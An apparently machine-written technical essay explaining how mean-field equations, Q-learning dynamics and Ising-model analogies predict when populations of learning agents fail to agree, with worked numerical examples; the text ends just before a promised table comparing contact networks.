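# Mean-field analysis of coordination failure in populations of deep learning agents

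## Many agents learning at once, and how the group can fail

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs (agents) learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from the rewards that follow its own actions. A deep learning agent stores what it has learned in a neural network. Each agent's rewards depend partly on what the others do, so a group can end up in a poor state even when every agent works as designed. Mean-field analysis, a method from statistical physics, is one way to predict when that will happen. It replaces the many other agents that an agent meets with their average.

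Coordination can fail even with two agents. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives an example in which each agent picks action A or action B, and both receive 10 if the actions match and 0 if they differ. Suppose each agent picks at random while it learns. When one picks A, the other also picks A half the time, so A earns 5 on average, and so does B. Both agents learn these averages correctly, but because the averages are equal, neither agent has a reason to prefer one action. Chance will leave each with a slight preference, and if the agents then act on preferences that conflict, they earn nothing.

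The same calculation applies to a thousand agents who meet in random pairs. As long as half choose A and half choose B, each action has an expected payoff of 5 for every agent.

### What a single agent learns

An action value, written Q(a), is an agent's estimate of the reward it can expect from action a. Q-learning corrects the estimate after every try:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward just received and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and a current estimate of 5, a reward of 10 moves the estimate to 5.5 and a reward of 0 moves it to 4.5. This stateless form suits a game that agents simply repeat. If actions also change the situation, the agent keeps a value for each action in each situation and adds to r the discounted value of the best action available in the next situation.

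The agent still has to turn values into choices. Under the softmax rule it chooses A over B with probability

P(A) = exp(Q(A)/T) / (exp(Q(A)/T) + exp(Q(B)/T))

where the temperature T sets how randomly it chooses. Take values of 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. At T = 10 the agent picks A about 52.5% of the time, at T = 1 about 73%, and at T = 0.1 practically always. (Many papers write β for 1/T.) Some randomness is necessary, since an agent that never tries an action cannot learn what it is worth, and designers commonly start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

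A table of values becomes impractical when there are many situations. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the situation as input and outputs a value for each action. Training draws random batches from a store of past experience and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between its estimates and the rewards that followed. These networks can be small. The one in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) has five inputs (the last actions of the agent and four neighbours), 96 hidden units and two outputs. It is a shared policy, meaning that one network chooses actions for many agents, in this case 900, and learns from all of them.

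Under independent learning, each agent updates its values from its own actions and rewards and keeps no record of what the others did. This greatly reduces the number of values to learn. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, count the values for seven agents with six actions each. Independent learners need 42 values per situation in total, while an agent that values every combination of actions needs 6⁷, or 279,936. Independent learning also suits the many applications, such as robotics, in which an agent cannot reliably observe the others' actions.

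### Why the environment will not hold still

The standard proof that Q-learning finds the right values assumes a stationary environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of each result. Other learners break that assumption. In the matching game, if the partner chooses A with probability p, then A is worth 10p and B is worth 10(1 − p). At p = 0.5, both are worth 5. If the partner's learning raises p to 0.8, A is worth 8 and B is worth 2, although the rules of the game have not changed. An independent learner may ignore other agents, but as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, their actions still help produce its rewards and observations. It therefore learns the value of its actions given how the others behaved during training.

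Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the general case in the same way. Each agent faces the true environment averaged over the current policies of all the others, and this averaged environment drifts as they update. In Yamaguchi's experiments, deep Q-learners had to reach a single goal on a grid, and the share of episodes in which all of them arrived dropped towards zero as the grid became more crowded. Drift is only part of the explanation, because success required every agent to arrive. In the largest population, which had 288 agents, if each agent independently arrived in 99% of episodes, all of them would arrive in only about 6%.

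Random exploration adds to the problem. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, as Matignon and colleagues note. With ε = 0.05, this is 64% for 20 agents and over 99% for 100. An agent in a large group therefore almost never sees what its actions would earn if no other agent were exploring.

The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that independent learners may fail to converge in theory, outside some special settings, but can still do well enough in practice. Claus and Boutilier saw this in their own game. Once the two agents used softmax choice with a falling temperature, they coordinated quickly, with about half the pairs settling on A and half on B. Whether the group agrees therefore depends on how randomly its members choose, and the next question is how much randomness prevents agreement.

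### Three kinds of game

"Failure to cooperate" can mean several things, and the payoffs determine which are possible. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the agent choosing the column.

In a coordination game the agents want the same outcome and have only to arrive at it together:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
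| **A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Traffic rules have this form, since different conventions can work as long as everyone follows the same one. For *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning.

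A social dilemma sets each agent's interest against the group's. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent cooperates (C) or defects (D). With one choice of the parameters in Weng and Lee's version, the payoffs are:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | −0.2, 1.2 |
| **D** | 1.2, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

In the dilemma, defecting gives an agent 0.2 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. If both defect, both get 0 when they could have had 1. Weng and Lee's 900 agents cooperated less the more they explored, and the cooperative outcomes that a square grid had supported disappeared in random contact networks. Weng and Lee argue that payoffs alone cannot explain the collapse, since dividing the population among ten separate networks delayed it. They may well be right, but this failure differs from the one in the matching game, because agents that all defect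 agree perfectly. A theory of when agreement breaks down therefore cannot be tested on cooperation rates in a dilemma without further argument.

In a competitive game one side's gain is the other's loss:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The row agent wants to match and the column agent wants to differ, so they have no joint success to miss. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar two-player ball game, in which the agent that drops the ball loses a point to its opponent. Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player game of pure competition, a designer can perfect one player without thinking about the other, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Coordination games offer no such guarantee. Keeping to the left, for example, is safe only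 if others do the same.

Many tasks mix these types. In the turn-taking game of *The Coordination Gap* (2026), each agent gains by winning the current round, but all do well if they alternate. Independent Q-learners without neural networks scored below agents that acted at random, and the shortfall grew as agents were added. This is partly a dilemma, because each learner takes the high reward when it can, and partly a lack of coordination, because the agents cannot signal whose turn it is. The score does not separate the two causes.

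### Three forms of coordination failure

When agents choose between two actions, A and B, the population's agreement level m is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. It is 0 when the population splits evenly, 1 when everyone chooses A, and −1 when everyone chooses B. A coordination failure is a group outcome that takes one of three forms.

**No agreement.** The agreement level stays near 0, as it does for the random choosers at the start.

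Claus and Boutilier's "climbing game" shows how agents can settle on a worse option. Two agents have three actions each. If both choose the first they get 11, if both choose the second 7, and if both choose the third 5, but if one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 30. Against a partner still choosing at random, the row agent averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or −6.33, from the first action, (−30 + 7 + 6)/3, or −5.67, from the second, and (0 + 0 + 5)/3, or 1.67, from the third. The action needed for the best outcome therefore looks the worst, even though the agent's estimate is accurate. The pair typically begins on the third action. The row agent then finds that the second earns 6 while its partner plays the third, and the partner follows. They stay at 7 because they lose 30 if either tries the first action alone. Matignon and colleagues ran plain Q-learners on this game 500 times,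 with an exploration schedule tuned for the best results they could get, and the pair reached the best joint action in 16% of runs.

**The agents' behaviour can fail to settle.** The agents keep reacting to one another, and the agreement level swings back and forth or wanders without repeating. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) reviews earlier studies that found regular cycles and chaos as well as fixed points in models of learning agents. A fixed point is a state of the population that the learning rule leaves unchanged, and it is stable if small disturbances die out.

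A group may fail in one of these ways because of how its agents affect one another or because of the agents themselves. The interaction structure is everything that determines how agents affect one another: who meets whom, how payoffs combine, what is shared and with what delay. It includes the contact network, which is the graph of who interacts with whom. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours in this graph. A population is well mixed if every agent is equally likely to meet every other. An agent defect is a fault that appears when the agent is tested alone and persists under every interaction structure tried.

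Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) make a similar distinction in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They define a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices while each agent takes the action it values most, and not from an agent's inability to act well alone. They concede that their measure, low total reward, does not distinguish the two cases. A bad group result is never enough to show that an agent is at fault, and a test that could show this must vary the agents and the structure separately.

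### What a mean-field model is

Following a thousand learners exactly requires tracking every agent's values and every dependence between neighbours. A mean-field model simplifies this by replacing the particular agents that each agent meets with the average behaviour of the population, called the mean field.

Suppose that 55% of a large, well-mixed population choose A in the matching game, so that m = 0.1. Choosing A is then worth 5.5 on average to each agent, and choosing B is worth 4.5. If every agent's value estimates reach these averages before it chooses again, the softmax rule gives the next share choosing A. At T = 1 this share rises to 73% and then to 99%. At T = 10, with nothing else changed, it falls to 52.5% and then to 51.2%. The even split is a fixed point in both cases, but it is stable only at the higher temperature, where the population loses whatever agreement it had.

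*An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) states the assumption behind this averaging, which is that an agent's neighbours choose independently of one another, each with the probabilities of the population as a whole. Real neighbours have been learning from each other, so the assumption is false to some degree in any contact network. In Wang and colleagues' simulations on four types of network, the error generally shrank as the population and the average degree grew. Rudd-Jones and colleagues object that averages of this kind remove the randomness of individual learning, so the predictions can diverge from what actual agents do. How much these errors matter has to be checked case by case.

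The name "mean field" also belongs to a training method. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train large groups in which each agent takes account of the others, and the number of joint actions made that infeasible. Their solution was to give each agent's Q-function the average action of its neighbours as an extra input. The approximation works because the neighbours' deviations from their own average sum to zero, which leaves only smaller, second-order errors. In a resource-allocation task with many agents, the method learned where others failed. The average there is something that the agents themselves use in order to learn better. In an analysis like that of Wang and colleagues the agents may know nothing of any average, and it is the researcher who uses it, to predict what a population of ordinary learners will do. (There are also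 mean-field games, which, as *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) explains, look for a state in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.) Only the predictive analysis can say in advance when a group will fail to coordinate. It proceeds in five steps:

1. Write an equation for the population's average behaviour from the agents' learning rule.
2. Calculate where agreement disappears and where learning stops settling.
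3. Check that the contact network and the population size allow averaging.
4. Test the predictions on deep Q-networks and on language models.
5. Decide whether the interaction structure or the agents are at fault.

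## Writing the population equation from the learning rule

A population equation describes how the share of agents choosing each action changes over time. The derivation begins with the update that one agent applies to its own values. Multiplied out, the Q-learning rule is

Q(a, t+1) = (1 − α) Q(a, t) + α r(t)

where t counts updates. An action value is thus a running average of past rewards, or, as *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) puts it, a discounted history. With α = 0.1, a reward from ten updates ago carries about 35% of the weight of the newest one.

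### From one agent's update to the Q-learning dynamics

Suppose that each update is very small and that updates come very often. The jumps then blur into a steady drift, and each value moves towards the expected payoff of its action, r(a), at a speed proportional to the remaining gap:

dQ(a)/dt = α (r(a) − Q(a))

The reward in any one round depends on luck, whereas r(a) is an average over what the other agents might do. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) justifies replacing the reward with r(a) by assuming that learning is much slower than interaction. Agents then play many rounds before their choice probabilities change noticeably, so good and bad luck average out and every action gets its share of trials.

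Write x(a) for the probability that the softmax rule gives to action a. Differentiating the rule shows that x(a) grows when the value of a rises faster than the average value does:

dx(a)/dt = (x(a)/T) · [dQ(a)/dt − Σ x(b) dQ(b)/dt]

The sum runs over all actions b. It remains to eliminate the values, so that only choice probabilities appear. Softmax allows this, because Q(a) equals T ln x(a) plus an amount that is the same for every action and therefore cancels. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives these steps for two players. The result is the Q-learning dynamics, which Tuyls and colleagues also derived, in 2003:

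dx(a)/dt = (α/T) · x(a) · { [r(a) − Σ x(b) r(b)] − T [ln x(a) − Σ x(b) ln x(b)] }

The first square bracket is the payoff advantage of action a, or how much more it earns than the agent's choices earn on average. The second pushes the agent towards randomness with strength T, making rarely chosen actions more likely and frequently chosen ones less likely. Without this push, the formula is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads in proportion to its advantage over the average. Biologists would read the extra term as mutation.

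With only two actions the equation becomes simpler. If x is the probability of choosing A, then

dx/dt = (α/T) · x(1 − x) · { [r(A) − r(B)] − T ln(x/(1 − x)) }

So far, the equation describes a single learner facing given payoffs. It also describes a population if all agents start with the same values and the population is well mixed. In that case, x is both each agent's probability of choosing A and the share of the population that chooses A. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) explicitly adopts both interpretations. The agreement level is m = 2x − 1.

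The two pushes explain why a 55% majority in the matching game grows at T = 1 and shrinks at T = 10. The payoff advantage of A over B is 10m, which is 1 at x = 0.55. The logarithm is about 0.2 there, and multiplying it by T gives a push towards randomness of 0.2 at T = 1 and 2 at T = 10. With α = 0.1, the majority gains about two percentage points per update at T = 1 and loses about a quarter of a point at T = 10. Agreement is never complete at a positive temperature because the logarithm grows without limit as x approaches 1, reaching 2.2 at x = 0.9 and 4.6 at x = 0.99.

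### Where the equation comes to rest

At a fixed point between 0 and 1 the two pushes cancel, which means that r(A) − r(B) = T ln(x/(1 − x)). Solving for x gives

x = exp(r(A)/T) / (exp(r(A)/T) + exp(r(B)/T))

This is the softmax rule again, with expected payoffs in place of learned values. Game theorists call such a state a logit quantal response equilibrium. Every agent chooses by softmax from the expected payoffs of its actions when all the other agents choose this way too. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, no agent could earn more by changing its own choice. As T falls towards 0, logit quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and as T grows they approach an even mixture of the actions.

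*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. In the quantal response equilibrium at T = 1, each agent cooperates with probability 0.227. Against such a partner, cooperating yields 0.68 on average and defecting yields 1.91, and applying softmax to the difference of 1.23 gives the same cooperation probability of 0.227.

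*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* notes that in coordination games with two actions, the Q-learning dynamics converge to a quantal response equilibrium from any mixed starting point. Agents may still fail to agree, because the even split in the matching game is such an equilibrium at every temperature. The even split is stable if, close to it, exploration pushes the population back more strongly than payoffs push it toward the more common action.

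### A population of agents that differ

Real learners start with different values and meet different partners. They also update only the value of the action they have just taken, so a choice probability does not fully describe their state. Suppose two agents have T = 1, one with values of 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B, the other with 1.5 and 0.5. Both choose A 73% of the time. If both then choose A and receive 5.5, the first agent's value for A stays the same, but the second agent's rises to 1.9, which raises its probability of choosing A to 80%.

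Hu, Leung and Leung (2019), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games*, therefore track the Q-values themselves. With two actions, A and B, each agent is a point in the plane of its two Q-values, and a large population is described by a density p(Q, t) over that plane. In every round, each agent picks an action by softmax and plays it against k opponents drawn at random from the whole population. It then updates the value of that action using the average of the k payoffs. Because the games are symmetric, a payoff depends only on the two actions, not on which player is which.

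Three equations describe the cloud:

1. v(a) = α · x(a) · (r(a) − Q(a)) is the speed at which an agent at point Q moves along the axis for action a. The factor x(a) is there because an agent that rarely takes an action rarely updates its value.
2. ∂p/∂t = − Σ ∂[p · v(a)]/∂Q(a) keeps count of the agents. The number in any small box on the plane changes only by the agents that enter it minus those that leave.
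3. x̄(a) = ∫ x(a) p dQ is the share of the whole population that chooses a, found by averaging the softmax probabilities over the cloud.

The population shares determine the expected payoffs, the payoffs determine how the points move, and the points' new positions determine the new shares. For a thousand agents with two actions each, this description replaces two thousand coupled equations.

The middle equation is a Fokker-Planck equation, which physicists use to describe particles that drift and also spread out at random. Here the random spreading is zero, which follows from letting both the number of agents n and the number of opponents k go to infinity, and from using the expected change in an agent's values instead of the actual change. Each opponent's choice probabilities equal the population average plus a deviation. The expected payoff in a pairwise game is linear in those probabilities,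 so only the average deviation matters. This average shrinks towards zero as k grows, until all agents in effect face one imaginary opponent who plays the population average.

The matching game shows how large k has to be. At an even split, with a value of 5 and α = 0.1, a single opponent moves the value to 5.5 or 4.5. With 50 opponents, the average payoff typically differs from 5 by about 0.7, so the value moves by about 0.07. Leung, Hu and Leung (2022), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-learning*, add a spreading term to account for the randomness the 2019 equation omits. One part of the term comes from the agent's own random choice, and another, which shrinks as 1/k, comes from the random draw of opponents. They found the 2019 equation noticeably inaccurate when k was small, and in some cases a population with few opponents per round ended in a different kind of outcome.

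To test their equation, Hu, Leung and Leung solved it numerically and compared the solution with simulations of 1,000 Q-learners, with k = 50 opponents per agent in one set and k = 999 in the other. They used a learning rate of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.5 (the inverse of their exploration parameter, 2), and averaged 100 runs per setting. The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a hawk-dove game, a stag hunt and a "choosing side" game that pays 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. In each game, the average values in the simulations almost coincided with the predicted curves, and the results for 50 opponents matched those for 999. The predictions also matched stag hunt simulations from three starting distributions, each of which led to a different course of learning.

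This is good evidence that the averaging works for simple learners in a well-mixed population, though it comes from comparing plotted curves rather than measuring the error. In the four-game comparison, the starting values gave one action a slight advantage. Without that advantage, some runs of the choosing-side game would have settled on left and others on right, and the average over runs would not have shown agreement on either.

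Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* that the same kind of equation holds for any smooth learning rule, not only Q-learning, provided that all agents use the same rule with the same settings and that agents in the same internal state receive the same reward. They warn against applying it to structured populations. In a contact network, the second condition fails because two agents in the same internal state can have quite different neighbours and so receive different rewards.

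### Two choices for the analyst

The population equation has to track the full distribution of agents' values, because softmax is nonlinear and the average alone doesn't determine how many agents choose each action. The error from using only the average grows as the values spread out. Suppose that at T = 1 half the agents value A above B by 4, and the other half value B above A by 2. On average A leads by 1, and an agent with exactly that lead would choose A 73% of the time. But the first half choose A 98% of the time and the second half 12%, so the actual share is 55%.

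*Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem fades over time under smooth regret matching. With this rule, an agent tracks its average regret for every action, meaning how much more that action would have earned than what the agent did, and chooses by softmax from these regrets. The equation for the mean regret contains the variance across agents, as the example above would suggest, but the variance falls as 1/t², so after ten times as many rounds only 1% of it is left. It falls because all agents in a population face the same average opponents and so receive the same feedback about the gap between A and B. Each new round counts for 1/t of an agent's running average, so the initial differences between agents shrink as 1/t.

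Once the differences have gone, the population follows the Q-learning dynamics given above, with a learning rate of 1 and time on a logarithmic scale. In one game, simulated with two populations of 100 agents each, the spread vanished within 14 steps. In a game with several equilibria, the initial spread may still influence which one the population reaches.

The mean is a riskier summary for Q-learners, because an ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it takes. With values of 9 for A and 4 for B at T = 1, it tries B about once in 150 rounds, so a mistaken value for B can persist for a very long time. If every agent updated all its actions in every round, the gap between any two agents' values would be multiplied by 1 − α each time, and with α = 0.1 it would fall to 1% of its initial size after 44 updates. Hu, Hu and colleagues say that differences between agents generally remain under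 Q-learning. The mean alone is enough if the agents start alike and stay close together, or if their rule updates all actions. Otherwise, the analyst should follow the whole distribution, at least until simulations show that the spread has become small.

The other choice is whether to add up or average the payoffs from an agent's neighbours. This changes the predictions because the fixed points depend only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature. In the earlier matching game at x = 0.55 and T = 10, with four neighbours per agent, averaging gives A an advantage of 1 against a push towards randomness of 2, so the agreement fades. Summing raises the advantage to 4, so the agreement grows. Summing over four neighbours has the same effect on the fixed points as dividing the temperature by four. In a network with unequal degrees, summing also makes well-connected agents behave as though they were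 less random than the rest.

Hu, Leung and Leung average over opponents, while the regret-matching model averages over neighbouring populations. Neither convention is more correct in general, so the equation has to use the training code's convention. A threshold temperature from one study can apply to another only if both use the same convention.

### Where the smooth equation misleads

The Q-learning dynamics lack the factor x(a) that appears in the 2019 population equation because their derivation updates every action value at every moment, while the standard algorithm updates only the chosen action's value. Goll and colleagues recount that Kaisers and Tuyls identified this discrepancy in 2010 and changed the algorithm to fit the equation. Their "frequency-adjusted" Q-learning takes larger steps for actions that the agent rarely chooses. The smooth equation is also accurate when agents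 play many rounds between updates, but this requires batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds.

For ordinary Q-learners, the error can be large. In *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022) compared the smooth equation with the average of 100 simulations. The equation did not match how learning progressed in the simulations even when all agents started with identical Q-values, and when starting values varied, it could predict a completely different outcome. An equation that tracked the distribution of Q-values and updated only the chosen action's value matched the simulations in both cases.

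Goll and colleagues studied the discrepancy in its simplest setting, with two agents playing the prisoner's dilemma described above at T = 1 and α = 0.01. They kept a Q-learning term that many analyses of repeated games leave out, which adds γ times the agent's highest current value to its reward after each round. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. In the smooth equation γ has no effect, because the term adds the same amount to both actions and cancels. The equation predicts that the agents will settle at 22.7% cooperation within a few hundred steps.

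With γ = 0.8, the real algorithm did not behave this way. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, became almost fully cooperative, and stayed that way for about two million steps. Anyone who stopped the experiment after one million steps would have concluded that selfish learners learn to cooperate. Cooperation then broke down, and the two agents began to oscillate indefinitely. A run that started near 50% cooperation reached the same oscillations after about 70,000 steps.

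The long cooperative phase is a very slow transient rather than an equilibrium, and it lasts because the agents hardly ever correct their values for defection. Two agents that always cooperate each receive 3 per round, and with γ = 0.8 the value of cooperating climbs to 3/(1 − 0.8), or 15. Defecting would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15, or 17, but an agent can learn this only by defecting. If its old value for defection is still near 0, at T = 1 it will defect about once in three million rounds.

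A similar lag produces the oscillations. When one agent almost always defects, its estimate of the value of cooperating is out of date. As that estimate slowly catches up, the agent begins to cooperate again, which makes defection more profitable for its partner. The partner then cooperates much less, and the two swap roles. To find where the oscillations begin, Goll and colleagues wrote a corrected equation that multiplies each update by the probability of the action. At T = 1, its fixed point is stable up to a discount factor of about 0.75. Above that, any small difference between the two agents grows into a lasting cycle.

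These numbers come from two agents playing a dilemma game, so they do not transfer to coordination among many agents. An analyst studying a population should still look at the action values as well as the choices, because a steady drift in the values can reveal that apparently settled behaviour is about to change.

The smooth equation still gives the correct quantal response equilibria, because multiplying a rate of change by a positive probability does not move the points where that rate is zero. Without discounting, the runs of Goll and colleagues did reach the predicted equilibrium, although by a different path. At the even split in the matching game, every agent tries A and B equally often, so without discounting the correction halves the speed of learning near that point but does not change its stability. The temperature at which agreement disappears can therefore be calculated from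 the smooth equation.

### What deep learners add

All of these equations describe agents with a short table of values. A deep Q-network departs from them in at least three ways.

In a network, the outputs for different actions share weights, so an update after choosing A will usually shift the value of B as well, by an amount that depends on the network and not on what B would have earned. Neither the smooth equation, where the value of B moves towards its own payoff, nor the corrected one, where it stays the same, describes this. Under a shared policy such as Weng and Lee's, a reward to one agent changes the values of all. Agents that receive the same inputs therefore have identical values, without the variety that the population equation was built to handle.

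The store of past experience adds a delay. In the equations, r(a) is the payoff against the population's current behavior, but a network that trains on stored rounds learns from payoffs earned against earlier versions of the population. The longer the store, the older those versions are. A large training batch drawn from the store does not restore the smooth equation, because the derivation needs a batch collected while all agents' choices stay fixed.

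The equations also assume a single situation that repeats. An agent whose network takes recent actions as inputs, as Weng and Lee's does, can cooperate after one pattern of actions and defect after another, so a single share x no longer describes its behavior. Theorists have extended the equations to games with changing situations, at first mostly for two agents. *A Pair-Approximation Method for Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Stochastic Games* covers many agents by tracking pairs of agents, whereas the mean-field equation tracks a single agent against an average.

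Adding all three features would produce an equation about as hard to understand as the simulation. Analysts usually leave them out, derive a prediction from the simple equation, and test whether deep learners match it. Language models that converse without further training have no update rule to start from, so the analyst has to measure how they respond to one another and build the rate equation from those measurements.

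## Calculating when agreement is lost

Suppose every agent in a population has k neighbours and chooses between A and B. An agent's payoff is the number of its neighbours that make the same choice.

### The mean-field threshold

In the mean-field model, every neighbour chooses A with probability (1 + m)/2, where m is the population's agreement level. Choosing A then earns k(1 + m)/2 on average and choosing B earns k(1 − m)/2, a difference of km. Softmax turns this difference into a probability:

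P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−km/T))

If every agent chooses this way, the new agreement level is 2P(A) − 1, which equals tanh(km/2T). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. The fixed points therefore satisfy

m = tanh(km/2T)

The even split, m = 0, always solves this equation. The slope of the right-hand side at m = 0, which is k/(2T), determines whether there are other solutions. For small z, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so one round of choices multiplies a slight majority by about k/(2T). As z grows, tanh(z) falls further below z. If the slope is 1 or less, every majority therefore shrinks, and the population returns to the even split. If the slope is above 1, a slight majority grows until the curve flattens enough to stop it. The threshold temperature, where the slope is exactly 1, is T = k/2.

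With four neighbours the threshold is 2. Suppose that chance produces an agreement level of 0.1. At T = 1.3 the next levels are 0.15, 0.23 and 0.34, and the population ends at 0.87. At T = 2.5 they are 0.080, 0.064 and 0.051, and the majority fades away. The stable levels for k = 4 are:

| Temperature | Agreement level m | Share choosing the majority action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 1.3 | 0.87 | 94% |
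| 1.8 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 2 or more | 0 | 50% |

Agreement falls to zero without a jump, but very steeply just below the threshold. At T = 1.98, 1% below the threshold, m is still 0.17. Agreement also changes slowly from round to round near the threshold. At T = 2.1 a slight majority takes about 14 rounds to halve, compared with one round at T = 4, so an experimenter who stops early can mistake a fading majority for a lasting one.

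*Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, by Blume and Durlauf, derives an equation of this form for people who like to conform. Physicists know it from the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet. When agents revise their choices at random moments and everyone interacts with everyone, the agreement level follows dm/dt = tanh(km/2T) − m, in the notation used here, over any fixed stretch of time, with an error that vanishes as the population grows. The Q-learning dynamics have the same threshold, because close to the even split the payoffs push the population away from it with strength km and randomness pushes it back with strength 2Tm. For the earlier matching game, where a match pays 10 and agents average their payoffs, the calculation gives a threshold of 5, which lies between the temperatures of 1 and 10 tried there.

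### When one action pays more

A small change to the payoffs lets the population settle on the worse option. Let a match on A pay 1.2 and a match on B still pay 1, with four neighbours as before. The fixed-point equation becomes

m = tanh((0.2 + 2.2m)/T)

At T = 1, the equation has a stable solution at 0.98, where nearly everyone chooses A, and another at −0.96, where nearly everyone chooses B. An unstable solution at about −0.17 separates them. If more than about 58% of the agents start on B, the population stays on B, although every agent would earn more if they all switched to A.

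Raising the temperature above about T = 1.64 eliminates the bad solution and leaves only the one with a majority for A. At T = 1.7, about 92% of agents choose A. A designer can therefore start training at a high temperature to bring the population to A, then lower the temperature slowly so that agents choose A more reliably. If training starts at a low temperature, the initial majority determines the outcome.

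Blume and Durlauf point out that the differential equation describes only the short run. In a finite population, random choices will eventually move the agents from B to A, and at low temperatures the population spends nearly all its time on A in the very long run. But the wait grows so quickly with the size of the population that anyone running a thousand agents can't count on seeing the move.

### Log-linear learning and the Ising model

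The mean-field calculation uses only the number of neighbours. Testing whether it matters who those neighbours are requires a rule that responds to particular neighbours. The economist Lawrence Blume introduced one in 1993, now called log-linear learning or logit dynamics. At each step, one randomly chosen agent calculates what A and B would earn against its neighbours' current actions and chooses between them by softmax. At T = 1.3, an agent with four neighbours chooses A 96% of the time if all four are playing A, 82% if three are, and 50% if two are.

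These agents are simpler than Q-learners. They know the payoffs, observe their neighbours and remember nothing. In return, their long-run behaviour has an exact description. Let M be the number of links in the contact network whose two ends match. When an agent switches from B to A, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as M does. The softmax rule makes a switch from B to A more likely than the reverse by a factor of exp(change in M/T). The only long-run distribution consistent with all these ratios gives each arrangement of actions a probability proportional to

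exp(M/T)

This is the Ising model, which physicists devised in the 1920s to explain magnets. Each atom points up or down, and neighbouring atoms tend to line up, with a strength J called the coupling. *Asymmetric games on networks* (Zimmaro, Galam and Javarone, 2024) gives the general translation from games to magnets. J is the sum of the two payoffs for matching minus the sum of the two payoffs for mismatching, all divided by four, so here J = (1 + 1 − 0 − 0)/4 = 1/2. The agents' temperature becomes the magnet's temperature. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) notes that log-linear learning is then the same process as Glauber dynamics, the standard way of simulating a magnet. Exact results about magnets therefore apply to the matching game.

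The translation also covers agents with different preferences. Zimmaro and colleagues consider a fully connected population in which half the agents prefer A and half prefer B. An agent's payoff from a match is 1 on its preferred action and 0.6 on the other. With payoffs averaged over neighbours, agents choose almost at random at T = 10. At T = 0.5 each group leans towards its own preferred action, and at T = 0.25 most of one group adopts the other group's preferred action. The threshold for agreement calculated from their equations is about T = 0.37, compared with 0.5 when agents like both actions equally and the payoff from a match is always 1. Opposed preferences therefore make agreement more fragile but do not rule it out.

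The formula exp(M/T) assumes that agents revise one at a time. If two neighbours on different actions revise at the same moment at a low temperature, each adopts the other's action and they remain mismatched. Many training programs update all agents together, and the formula does not hold in general for that case. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) studies this variant.

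The other condition concerns measurement. Averaging m over many runs hides agreement, as in the choosing-side game, and so does averaging over one very long run. Agreement is visible in the distribution of m. For random networks in which all agents have the same degree, *Finite-size scaling functions of the phase transition in the ferromagnetic Ising model* (2021) describes a distribution with two peaks below the threshold, one for each action, and a single bell curve around 0 above it. An experimenter should therefore plot the final agreement levels of separate runs, or average their absolute values.

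### The same agents on different contact networks

Now keep the agents, the game and the number of neighbours fixed, and change only the wiring. In one population each agent has four neighbours picked at random. In the other the agents sit on a square grid, each next to the four nearest. The mean-field equation cannot tell these populations apart. The exact results for large populations of log-linear learners, with a ring added for comparison, are:

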